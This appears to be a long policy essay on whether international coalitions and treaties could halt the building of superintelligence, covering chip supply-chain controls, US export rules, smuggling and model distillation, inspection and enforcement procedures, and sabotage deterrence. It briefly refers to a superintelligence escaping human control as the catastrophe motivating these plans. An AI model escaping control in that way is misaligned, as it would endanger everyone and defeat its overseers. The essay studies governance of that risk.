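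In the invented game, one government puts the risk of catastrophe at 11 per cent if it builds alone and 16 per cent in a race. It should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will build is below about 18 per cent. It would therefore keep to the agreement after the good search but abandon it after the poor one, even though neither search found anything. A second government, which puts those risks at 20 and 25 per cent, would keep to the agreement after either search, because its threshold is about 74 per cent. Better detection is therefore most valuable for governments that are only moderately worried about AI.

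A government that suspects cheating can usually wait for better evidence, because it still has its declared chips. A rival with 100,000 hidden H100s would need almost ten months to reach 10^27 FLOP, while Colossus 2 would need 19 days. With a cluster that size, a government that learned of the project after nine months could still reach the same total at about the same time, if it had kept the staff and methods for such a large run. The declared chips therefore make cheating less attractive, though using them this way would start the race that the treaty was meant to prevent.

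It would also make an agreement's collapse more dangerous. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, criticises Plan A for adding "dry tinder", meaning a large stock of chips that companies could quickly turn to forbidden research if the rules broke down. Governments could reduce that danger by dismantling most of the declared chips. But a hidden stock of 100,000 chips, which would hardly matter among hundreds of millions, might then be one of the largest in the world.

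## Can a coalition that controls chip-making start without everyone?

If governments controlled who could buy new chips, they would have fewer hidden ones to find. A handful of countries make the machines and parts needed to produce any advanced AI chip. Some supporters of a halt think these countries could agree to one first and bring in the rest later. Members would refuse to sell advanced chips to outsiders and share supervised data centres with any country that joined.

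The objection assumes that rivals can build autonomous AI, and the plan aims to take away that ability by limiting their access to chips. Even a government that doesn't fear superintelligence can't train one without chips. How well this works depends on how much of the supply chain the first members control and on what the strongest outsider already has.

### The supply chain

Nvidia designs most AI chips, but Google designs its own, called TPUs, with another American firm, Broadcom. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Broadcom had doubled its shipments of TPU computing power in one quarter.

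A factory then uses light to print the design on a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML makes machines that use it. Older machines use 193-nanometre light. A factory can make fairly advanced chips with them by exposing each layer several times, but this is slower and spoils more chips. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, has to use this method because it can't buy the newer machines.

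TSMC makes almost all the processors in only a couple of plants, according to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group that drafted MIRI's treaty. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Where | How concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, with AMD, Google and Broadcom | United States | The vast majority of AI chips |
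| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | Netherlands | One supplier |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | Almost all AI processors |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Three firms dominate |

The United States also has legal power over factories abroad. Under its foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan for a buyer in Brazil may need an American licence if it was made with American technology or software.

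China is trying to copy every stage of chip-making. The MIRI team says progress is slow because the hardware is so complex. It also says that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined, it would be "virtually impossible" for anyone else to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. That claim is plausible, but it assumes that China, the one country seriously trying to build a second supply chain, has already joined.

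### How soon would a cut-off bite?

The owner of a data centre can stop renting out chips within days. If a coalition stops selling finished chips, an outsider keeps the ones it has but can't add to them. Withholding memory or fabrication stops a foreign chip designer once its stocks run out, probably within months. A ban on lithography machines takes longest to have an effect, because a factory's existing machines can keep working for years, though less reliably without the maker's engineers and spare parts.

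In a race, a ban on finished chips would quickly reduce China's share of the world's AI compute. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. The capacity added each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's total stock grows at the same rate and China can add nothing, China's share would fall to about 4 per cent after one year and 1.6 per cent after two.

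The ban helps much less during a halt, because the coalition has stopped too and what the outsider can do depends on how many chips it already has. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates imply that China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips could perform 10^27 FLOP in about two weeks. The MIRI team points out that chips break down and go out of date. But if a tenth failed every year, China would still have about 1.2 million after five years, enough to perform the same computation in under four weeks.

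Wear matters more for a small country. If a tenth of its chips fail each year and it can't replace them, each H100 it starts with will perform about 1.19 × 10^23 FLOP on average before it breaks. A country that starts with fewer than about 8,400 H100s would therefore never reach 10^27 FLOP, however long it ran them. Better algorithms would lower that number, but such a country would have little compute for developing them.

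So a coalition could start without most of the world. It couldn't start without China and rely on chips alone.

### Who would go first?

Aguirre would start with an American pause and leave the international agency for later. This version is the easiest to start, and the foreign direct product rule gives Washington the legal means to pressure others. But if nobody follows, the pause gains only about six months, which is how long Scher and colleagues expect a Chinese company to take to catch up.

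Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead from the start. They think those two could attract nearly every other country, since most depend on trade with one or the other. A coalition led by both would be the most effective version but also the hardest to start.

| First members | What they control | Who is outside | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | Most chip design, and foreign chips made with American technology | China and everyone else | About six months before a rival catches up |
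| United States and its allies | The whole chain for the best chips | China | China has millions of chips already and is building its own chain |
| United States and China, then their allies | The whole chain, and the main attempt to copy it | Smaller countries | Neither government has offered a halt |
| Middle powers | Lithography, fabrication and most memory | The United States and China | Both superpowers can put pressure on them |

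The middle powers look surprisingly strong in theory, because the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea host more of the chip-making bottlenecks than the United States does. European states could start a small coalition with open membership and invite the Asian chip-making countries to join. Both superpowers would need something from the coalition, and neither could easily call it a plot by the other.

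In practice, the chip-making countries other than the United States could not do much against American wishes. Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, and TSMC's largest customers are American. ASML needs American parts for its machines. The United States also has the most chips by far, so a cut-off in supply would hurt it later than it would hurt any other country.

Middle powers could attach conditions to what they sell. Taiwan could refuse to ship any AI processor whose serial number isn't in a shared registry, and South Korea could do the same with memory. This would keep new chips from going untracked, which any later treaty needs, though it wouldn't stop anyone from building superintelligence. The burden would also be small enough that Washington might not object.

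Taiwan complicates every version that includes China, because Beijing claims the island and won't sign a treaty with it as a state. But chip inspectors could work there under an arrangement like the one used by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has inspected Taiwan's nuclear facilities for decades even though Taiwan isn't a member.

### What outsiders could still do

The MIRI team admits that outsiders can weaken a coalition even if they never build superintelligence. Members have to pay to monitor them. Companies might move forbidden research to countries outside the agreement, or lobby their own governments to stay out because foreign competitors have fewer rules. A few leading researchers who emigrated could greatly help a small programme.

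To prevent some of this, the treaty's research ban has "do-not-assist" rules that apply to a member's citizens and companies wherever they are. Researchers who moved abroad to continue banned work would risk arrest. To enforce these rules, a member state would have to find out what its citizens are doing in a country that won't help it. The rules would probably deter a well-known company more than a determined individual.

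The team wants at least as many countries to join as have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That is ambitious, since almost every state is a party, but it may not be enough. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, North Korea left, and all four are thought to have nuclear weapons. The world has survived that, but the team thinks it would not survive even one country outside the agreement having an uncontrolled superintelligence. Supply looks easier to control for AI than for nuclear weapons, because many countries can mine uranium and very few can make advanced chips.

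### The American rule on remote access

A recent American rule gives some evidence of what denying chips to rivals can do. For years Chinese companies got round the ban on importing Nvidia's best chips by renting them abroad. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, restricted this. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains the terms.

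Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". A coalition would have the same kind of leverage over an operator in Malaysia, for example, which may not care about Washington's view of its customers but does want to buy next year's chips.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. That many chips could pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 39 days but would need about a century to reach 10^27. The rule combines the chips in data centres linked to work as one, but a company could rent smaller amounts at many unconnected sites. Twenty sites just under the threshold would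 provide about 15,000 H100s, which would be little use for one large training run but very useful for serving customers.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because someone might divert them to China. American companies operating there are exempt if they report their shipments. Another part of the rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to have their advanced chips made at foreign factories.

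Within days of the announcement, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. Data centres in Asia were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The hourly rental price of a B300, a Blackwell chip, had fallen 7 per cent since the end of October, though prices can fall for other reasons.

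The Moonshot forecast comes from unnamed people and describes the worst case for one company. A company that releases models half as often might still make more than half as much progress, because each new model could be a bigger improvement. Still, a company that could easily replace American chips with Chinese ones would have no reason to expect such a delay.

### Smuggling and copying

Before the rule, Moonshot had done well with limited resources. Its Kimi K3, released in July, approached the performance of leading American systems (Yu, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, explained this by saying that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which Chinese firms may not buy, and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (ChinaTechNews.com, *Moonshot used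 banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). He gave no public proof, and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. But the charge is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025.

Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale and switching between access methods to avoid detection. Distilling American models seems to be common. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output to train Chinese ones.

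Distillation weakens a chip embargo because a model trained on another model's outputs benefits from the compute used to train that other model. A coalition therefore has to control access to its best models as well as its chips. American companies have started to do this, with some success. The Business Times reported that Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but fell behind schedule, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. The new limits on overseas computing could delay the release until early 2027 or later.

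Meanwhile, on 23 November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size. A chip shortage gives engineers a strong reason to find ways to use less computing power, and those methods remain useful when chips are plentiful again.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates of the Chinese lag range from almost nothing to most of a year. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the gap in April as "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 per cent ahead of its Chinese rivals in March (reported in Business Today, 2026). *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared models that anyone can download with those that companies keep to themselves. The best open models are Chinese, so this comparison roughly indicates the gap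 between the countries, but it leaves out any Chinese model that isn't open. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggested that the new restrictions could put Chinese models up to nine months behind.

The gap is much wider on some dangerous abilities than in average scores. In British and American government tests of hacking, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). But a model that trails the leaders can still do harm. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which Z.AI's GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

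In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that a government considering a pause needs to know how the gap between American and Chinese models would change if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese progress into a homegrown part, from China's own chips, researchers and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggling, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. The second part would shrink during an American pause, because once Chinese companies had copied the best American models, they would have nothing newer to copy.

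Suppose China is *g* months behind and, without American help, advances at a fraction *r* of the usual American speed. It then needs *g*/*r* months to catch up with a paused United States. If the gap is six months, catching up takes six months when *r* is 1, a year when *r* is 1/2, and two years if chip controls cut *r* to 1/4.

Nobody has measured *r*, and AI that speeds up research could raise it. But under the formula, export controls complement a pause by lowering *r*, which makes the pause last longer. They can't make it last indefinitely unless they bring *r* down to zero.

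### Why denial can backfire

Tighter US chip restrictions reduce China's access to chips in the short term but also give Beijing more reason to speed up its own production, according to experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026).

Chinese chip production is clearly not enough yet. Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that Moonshot stopped accepting new Kimi K3 subscribers in July because it was short of computing power. Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in Indonesia, which they would not need to do if they had plenty of good Chinese ones. But shortages make customers more willing to accept inferior chips, and their orders help pay for the development of better ones.

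Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories behind them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence. China would need less time because it already has designers, factories and a government willing to pay. If, for example, China would become self-sufficient in ten years while buying American chips and in six without them, denying it chips would slow it for six years but shorten American leverage by four. That trade-off would work very well for someone who wants a two-year pause. For ControlAI, which wants twenty years, the leverage would run out too early either way, and its main use is to get China to sign an agreement before then.

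Denying rivals chips also has a political drawback. When Amodei proposed slowing down and tightening chip controls in the same essay, Beijing called it a bid for hegemony. Washington's language supports that reading. In announcing the November rule, BIS (2026) called the United States the global leader in "super intelligence technology" and said the rule would keep others from exploiting American technology in ways that threaten national security. BIS didn't mention loss of control, or anything China could do to have the restriction lifted.

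Cutting China off also creates a military danger. While Chinese companies depend on TSMC's chips, China would lose a great deal if a war over Taiwan destroyed the factories. The more completely the coalition cuts China off, the less China would lose from their destruction, and the more it might gain by depriving everyone else of the chips.

### Trading access for compliance

A coalition could avoid some of these costs by selling access instead of refusing it. The MIRI team proposes that members get to use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial work. Richer members would pay for much of the early monitoring and give poorer ones technical help. Countries outside would get no chips, and members might ban imports of their AI services. (The team also has harsher measures for outsiders who try to build superintelligence.)

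The offer should appeal to most countries. If the United States has received 72 per cent of the world's new AI compute and China 10 per cent, all other countries have shared the remaining 18 per cent. A country with almost no chips gives up very little by promising not to train a frontier model, and would gain a lot from a reliable share of someone else's data centre. The offer would also address *Qiushi*'s complaint that a few rich countries have nearly all the large models.

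China has more to give up, but it also needs the chips. The coalition could offer Chinese companies a lot of computing power for running approved models, supplied as small groups of chips with slow connections between them. In return, China would accept inspectors and the same caps as everyone else.

If these chips were in China, the government could expel the inspectors and keep the hardware, and if they were in the United States, Washington could turn them off whenever the two countries quarrelled. A third country such as Malaysia or Singapore might suit both, since China couldn't seize the chips and Washington couldn't cut them off without the host's help. The November rule restricts this kind of arrangement, but it requires a licence rather than banning it completely. Washington could therefore offer a licence to any data centre that let inspectors check what its Chinese customers were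 doing.

Access would have to be worth a lot to restrain a government that thinks catastrophe is unlikely. If inspectors in the invented game catch half of all cheats, access must be worth more than 10, the value of winning the race, to restrain a government that puts the risk at 5 per cent. A government that puts the risk at 8 per cent gains only 2 by cheating, so access worth a little over 4 would be enough. Inducements are therefore most useful with governments that already partly believe in the danger.

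China would also be wary of stopping work on its own chip industry in exchange for access, because it would then depend even more on countries that had just shown they were willing to cut it off. It would probably insist on keeping its factories, with inspectors counting the chips they made. The coalition would lose some of its leverage but would know where the new chips went. That may be the better deal, because a treaty can cope with Chinese chips in monitored data centres much more easily than with chips nobody has counted.

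### Would the chip-making countries bind themselves?

The founders of such a coalition must accept the limits they impose on others. So far the United States has used its leverage only to restrict others. The November rule doesn't limit what American companies may train, and it exempts American companies in the five newly restricted countries from the licence requirement.

The US government has also found it hard to keep to one system. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. A coalition could have used a similar system to reward members, although the rule itself was not a halt. American companies and allied governments protested. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. A country that had joined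 an agreement in exchange for a place in the top tier would have lost its reward within months.

Countries sometimes accept unequal terms if they get something in return. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their bombs while the other members promised never to build any. Almost every country signed, partly for the promised help with civilian nuclear power. But China was one of the five, and it is unlikely to accept the lesser role in an AI agreement. An agreement that let American companies continue towards superintelligence while Chinese ones stopped would also do nothing about the risk of the American companies losing control of their AI.

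The founders could make the offer more believable by making the first concession. The United States could open one of its largest data centres to the inspectors it wants to send to China, or pass a cap that takes effect on the day China adopts the same one. If China refused, the United States would give up nothing under the conditional cap. The cap would also be the first real test of whether China will hold back if America does.

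## What can be done about a state that refuses or cheats?

A coalition that controls the chips and inspects the data centres may still discover that a government has broken the rules or never accepted them. The outcome then depends on whether anyone is willing and able to stop that government. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues addresses this in more detail than the other proposals, setting out a procedure that starts with a written question and can escalate to an air strike.

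### From a question to an air strike

If American satellites photographed an undeclared building in western China with enough cooling equipment for 100,000 H100s, the United States would raise its concern with China and send a copy to the treaty's Executive Council. China would have to acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and explain the building within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation, but Scher and colleagues think AI moves too fast for that, and even five days may be too long.

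If Washington wasn't satisfied with the explanation, it could ask the Council for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. Once the Council called for one, China would have 24 hours to open the building. Meanwhile, other members could watch the site and search any people or vehicles that left it. Both governments would have to approve the inspectors, and no country would normally have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

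If the Council then found a violation, it could demand extra monitoring, make China give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions" under Article XII. These include cyberattacks on the project, seizure of its chips and military strikes on its hardware. They are meant as a last resort, so except in an emergency, members must first try measures such as restrictions on trade and assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. An attacker would have to limit harm to civilians and publish a statement of what it was attacking, why, and what would make it stop. It could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the attack afterwards.

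| Step | Time limit | Whose agreement it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation from the suspect | 5 days | Nobody's |
| Challenge inspection | Access within 24 hours of the Council's call | Every Council member's |
| Finding of a violation, with penalties | None | Every Council member's |
| Protective action | None | Nobody's, though the Council reviews it afterwards |

The Council would start with only two members, the United States and China, and the draft doesn't exclude either from deciding its own case. Either could therefore apparently block an inspection of its own buildings. This is a serious flaw because inspection, the step most likely to settle the matter peacefully, would need the suspect's consent, while an air strike would not.

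Another version of the treaty avoids the problem by letting a majority of its council order an inspection. The council has fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. This version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It is probably harder to get the United States and China to sign, because neither would want other countries to be able to vote inspectors into its military bases.

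If a government vetoed an inspection, both countries would still run their own intelligence efforts, and the treaty's technical body would have to give them everything it learned. The veto would make the government that used it look guilty, and its rival would have to decide whether to attack without having seen inside the building.

The procedure is fast enough for the building in the example, since 100,000 H100s need almost ten months to perform 10^27 FLOP. It is barely fast enough for a data centre the size of Colossus 2, which needs 19 days. Even if somebody raised the alarm on the first day, only eight days would remain after five days for the explanation, two for the Council, one for access and three for the inspection. Sanctions usually take months or years to hurt, so the other members would need a way to switch off the chips or would have to attack.

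*A Narrow Path* proposes international institutions for its second phase, called Phase 1, that are also meant to withstand rogue development by states and private groups. These institutions would lead to an international system of AI oversight. The phase includes GUARD, a joint global project on alignment. Members of a shared project have something to lose by cheating, because the others could expel them, although an expelled country would keep whatever it had already learned.

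### Refusing, cheating and leaving

A country that never signs the treaty hasn't violated it and has no duty to answer questions, but the draft still allows members to act against it. Members must help with reasonable efforts to stop it from building superintelligence, or at least not obstruct them, and Article XII permits force against non-members too. MIRI describes escalating from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling hardware. Most countries outside the treaty would have few chips, so denying them more would usually be enough.

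A member that cheats in secret is harder to deal with, because somebody has to prove it. Twenty-four hours' notice of an inspection gives the cheat time to wipe its disks, but not to remove 100,000 chips without anyone noticing. The draft makes undeclared clusters illegal in themselves, so inspectors who find one don't have to work out what it was computing.

A member may also leave openly. The draft requires twelve months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year the departing country must hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and it remains subject to Article XII afterwards. Scher and colleagues say they found no precedent for such strict conditions. A government leaving for some ordinary reason might comply, but one leaving to build superintelligence would keep its chips, and with a large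 data centre it could finish the training long before the twelve months were up. The rule would at least settle any argument about that government's intentions, since keeping its chips after announcing its departure would already put it in breach.

### Governments that can't control their own companies

A government may sign an agreement in good faith and still fail to make its companies or provinces obey. An entry in a hackathon that ControlAI co-hosted examined this problem by applying *A Narrow Path* to China. *A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators that are independent of politicians and can shut down companies. Chinese regulators answer to the Party, and one under pressure might overlook small breaches at a favoured company and eventually hide large ones.

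Local officials might help the company too. They win promotion by bringing in growth and investment, and a leading AI laboratory offers both. When Beijing tried to clean up the country's air between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. A company might also cheat without official help, for instance by training several models just below the legal limit and merging them into a stronger one.

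These scenarios are invented, and some of the evidence for them supports the opposite conclusion. In 2020 the authorities stopped the stock-market launch of Ant Group, a huge financial company, at the last minute after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised China's financial regulation. That shows how little independence Chinese regulators have, but also that Beijing can stop a giant company almost overnight. The provinces stopped concealing pollution once the central government sent its own inspectors. So China's leaders probably could enforce a treaty they cared about, and the main danger is that they would stop caring about it.

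The hackathon entry proposes working with China's Party-led system instead of demanding independent regulators. Party committees already sit inside technology companies and could watch for violations. International inspectors could offer local officials equipment and training, which would also let the inspectors see more. Inspectors already work with regulators under Party-led ministries in China's nuclear power industry. The entry warns that the United States and its leading laboratories may currently be the bigger obstacle to international rules.

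From abroad, a company that has corrupted its regulator looks much like a secret government project. The draft requires a government that discovers an illegal training run in its own territory to stop and report it. Other members should treat such a report as a sign of good faith, because if they respond with sanctions, the next government that discovers an illegal run will not report it.

The ozone treaty shows how a violation can be detected and stopped. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned refrigerant gas, were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China, mainly to Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government cracked down on the factories and emissions fell, without anyone having to decide whether the government itself was guilty. But CFC-11 was detectable because it spreads around the world, where any laboratory can measure it, and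 an illegal training run leaves no such trace.

### What earlier treaties achieved

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the draft treaty, Scher (2025) says arms-control agreements show that a ban on superintelligence isn't a crazy idea, but not that it would be easy. This is fair, because those agreements have a mixed record.

North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions even though the country was no longer a member of the treaty. Sanctions can make a determined government poorer without changing its policy, and North Korea continued its nuclear weapons program.

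The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspectors. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Moscow blamed bad meat. The United States suspected the truth, but Russia admitted it only in 1992. A state that suspects cheating can do little about it without a right to inspect, which is why a veto over challenge inspections would be so damaging.

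Members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, stopped buying ozone-destroying chemicals from countries outside it and later stopped selling to them. A country that stayed out lost both customers and suppliers, and eventually every country joined. Trade measures can therefore recruit members as well as punish cheats. However, companies had substitutes for the banned chemicals, and much less money was at stake than in AI. Scher puts the market for these chemicals at around $10 billion when the treaty was made and very roughly estimates that the AI industry is thirty times as large.

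An attack on a state's weapons programme may set it back and still leave outsiders knowing less about what remains. In 2010 a cyberweapon called Stuxnet, reportedly American and Israeli, destroyed many of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States followed nine days later. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It reached a new understanding with them that September, but it also renewed its threats to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty when European governments moved to restore UN sanctions. The loss of inspections would be worse with AI, because a government could keep copies of a model's weights in another city, and only inspectors could establish that it had destroyed them.

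*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another page from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the American strike on Iran as a precedent for enforcing a treaty. The strike is a better precedent for powerful states acting alone, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't authorise its members to bomb one another and the Security Council hadn't approved the attack.

### Why AI leaves less room for failure

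If its supporters are right about the danger, a ban on superintelligence has to prevent the kind of failure that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* compares the creation of a single superintelligence with a mass exchange of nuclear weapons. After North Korea's first nuclear test, other countries had years to sanction it, negotiate with it and improve their defences. If a superintelligence escaped control, there might be nobody left who could enforce the ban.

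Small yearly risks add up over a long ban. If the chance that somebody secretly builds autonomous AI is 1 per cent a year, the chance over twenty years is about 18 per cent. Keeping the twenty-year risk below 5 per cent requires a yearly risk below about 0.26 per cent. No arms-control treaty has been shown to be that reliable against a government determined to cheat.

Scher points to other differences. Governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies build AI. The most useful AI is also the most dangerous, and much of the world doesn't yet see AI as a threat the way it sees chemical or nuclear weapons. But enforcement is easier in one respect, because a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner too, while a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage.

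Time may also be short. *The Scramble*, an essay about how governments would manage superintelligence, predicts that the first phase will resemble the Cuban Missile Crisis more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That crisis lasted thirteen days, and about fifteen people around President Kennedy made the main American decisions with poor information. If the essay is right, governments won't have years to set up a technical agency. The draft treaty's short deadlines suit such a crisis, but they are useless unless inspectors are already hired and there is agreement on which buildings they may enter.

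### Is force legal?

The UN Charter forbids countries to use force against one another, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force under Chapter VII, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Article XII of the draft treaty invokes self-defence and says that the scale and speed of the threat may require members to act first.

That greatly stretches the usual meaning of self-defence. Many lawyers accept that a country may strike first against an attack that is about to happen, but training a model isn't an armed attack, and a system that might become dangerous next year is hardly an imminent threat. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from building nuclear weapons, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

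Treaty members could argue that they all accepted Article XII by signing, but that argument doesn't apply to a country that never signed, and the UN Charter overrides other treaties where they conflict. The safest legal course would be to seek the Security Council's approval first. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto that approval, so this could work against a small country that none of them would protect, but not against any of the five.

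Governments sometimes break these rules, and one that feared extinction probably would. The law still matters because countries are less likely to join a treaty that seems to permit attacks on them. After the invasion of Iraq, the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, asked for comments on a draft strategy for enforcing nuclear rules. Many European and developing-country commentators saw the United States as a "rogue cop" and seemed more afraid of American power than of weak enforcement. Their fear had some basis, since the United States had invaded over weapons that turned out not to exist. Article XII requires only "credible evidence", and the country that wants to attack decides whether it has any.

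Most arms-control treaties leave out the use of force. Scher and colleagues included it in the text because they think a clear threat deters better, and because a written article can also limit what attackers may do.

### Attacking a nuclear power

Iraq in 1981 and Iran in 2025 had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States and China have them, and are also the countries most able to build superintelligence. Under the treaty, each would have promised not to retaliate against a justified attack, but a government that had secretly broken the treaty's other terms would be unlikely to keep that promise while missiles were hitting its data centres.

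The invented game gives a rough idea of when an attack would make sense. Suppose a government discovers its rival building autonomous AI, and an attack would certainly stop the project and do no harm unless it led to nuclear war. If nuclear war is as bad as any other catastrophe in the game, attacking is better than racing only if it is less likely to cause a catastrophe. A government that puts the risk of catastrophe from a race at 5 per cent should attack only if the chance of nuclear war is below 5 per cent, while one that puts it at 25 per cent could accept any chance of nuclear war below 25 per cent.

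The threat in Article XII is therefore most believable from a government that is very frightened of AI. A government that signed mainly for access to chips would probably protest and then start building too.

### Can a treaty do what its authors ask?

Some critics think the remedy is far too weak for the danger its supporters describe. One compares it to warning that drug cartels are about to fight a war on your street and then asking the homeowners' association to condemn violence. This critic argues that only something like a world government, or a ruthless worldwide hunt for everyone who knows how to build advanced AI, would match the threat. Supporters of restraint would then have to accept the risk of nuclear war with China, and the critic doubts that even these measures would work.

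The comparison is unfair because the draft provides for inspectors in data centres and threats to bomb the ones that governments hide. A few powerful countries could agree to that without forming a world government. But the critic is right that the draft could not enforce itself. If Washington and Beijing lost interest, the Council would reach no decisions and nobody would carry out the threats.

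*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* argues that a government that really understood the danger would want the ban enforced, because its own leaders and their children would die if it failed. It says that people who expect a country to cheat are imagining leaders who see a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance that everyone dies, and who might well take that gamble. Yudkowsky and Soares think the true odds are far worse, and that building superintelligence with anything like today's methods would be suicide. They add that even a leader who disagreed probably wouldn't risk an attempt if the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all made it clear that they would treat it as a threat to their lives.

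This argument is convincing about small countries. If most major powers are frightened enough to act together, they can make cheating a very bad bet for any other country, whatever its leaders believe about AI.

The same page points out that North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons, because it knows that nobody would win a nuclear war. But North Korea did build them, and its leaders could own them safely and decide later whether to use them. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a government that builds a superintelligence won't get to decide later whether to use it, so North Korea's restraint offers little reassurance.

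The reply is weakest if the sceptical leader is in Washington or Beijing. Smaller countries could impose sanctions or withhold chip-making equipment, but no coalition is strong enough to bomb American or Chinese data centres without risking a nuclear war. The ban would therefore last only if both governments stayed frightened of autonomous AI, through several changes of leadership and perhaps decades in which nothing went wrong.

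## Can the threat of sabotage do the work of a treaty?

A treaty lasts only while both Washington and Beijing want it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the two governments could restrain each other without one, because each can sabotage the other's AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one government starts to build autonomous AI anyway, they would have the other disable the project.

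### Why a rival's project would invite attack

A government that sees a rival getting close to superintelligence has a reason to stop the project whether or not it expects the rival to keep control of the system. A rival that keeps control may be able to dominate everyone else, and one that loses control puts everyone in danger. The threat of sabotage under MAIM could therefore restrain even a leader who doesn't fear losing control of AI, which a treaty based on that fear can't do.

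Attacks also look feasible. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, points out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer that tried to protect against all of this would fall behind its competitors. A government that expects to lose its project before finishing it has little reason to start.

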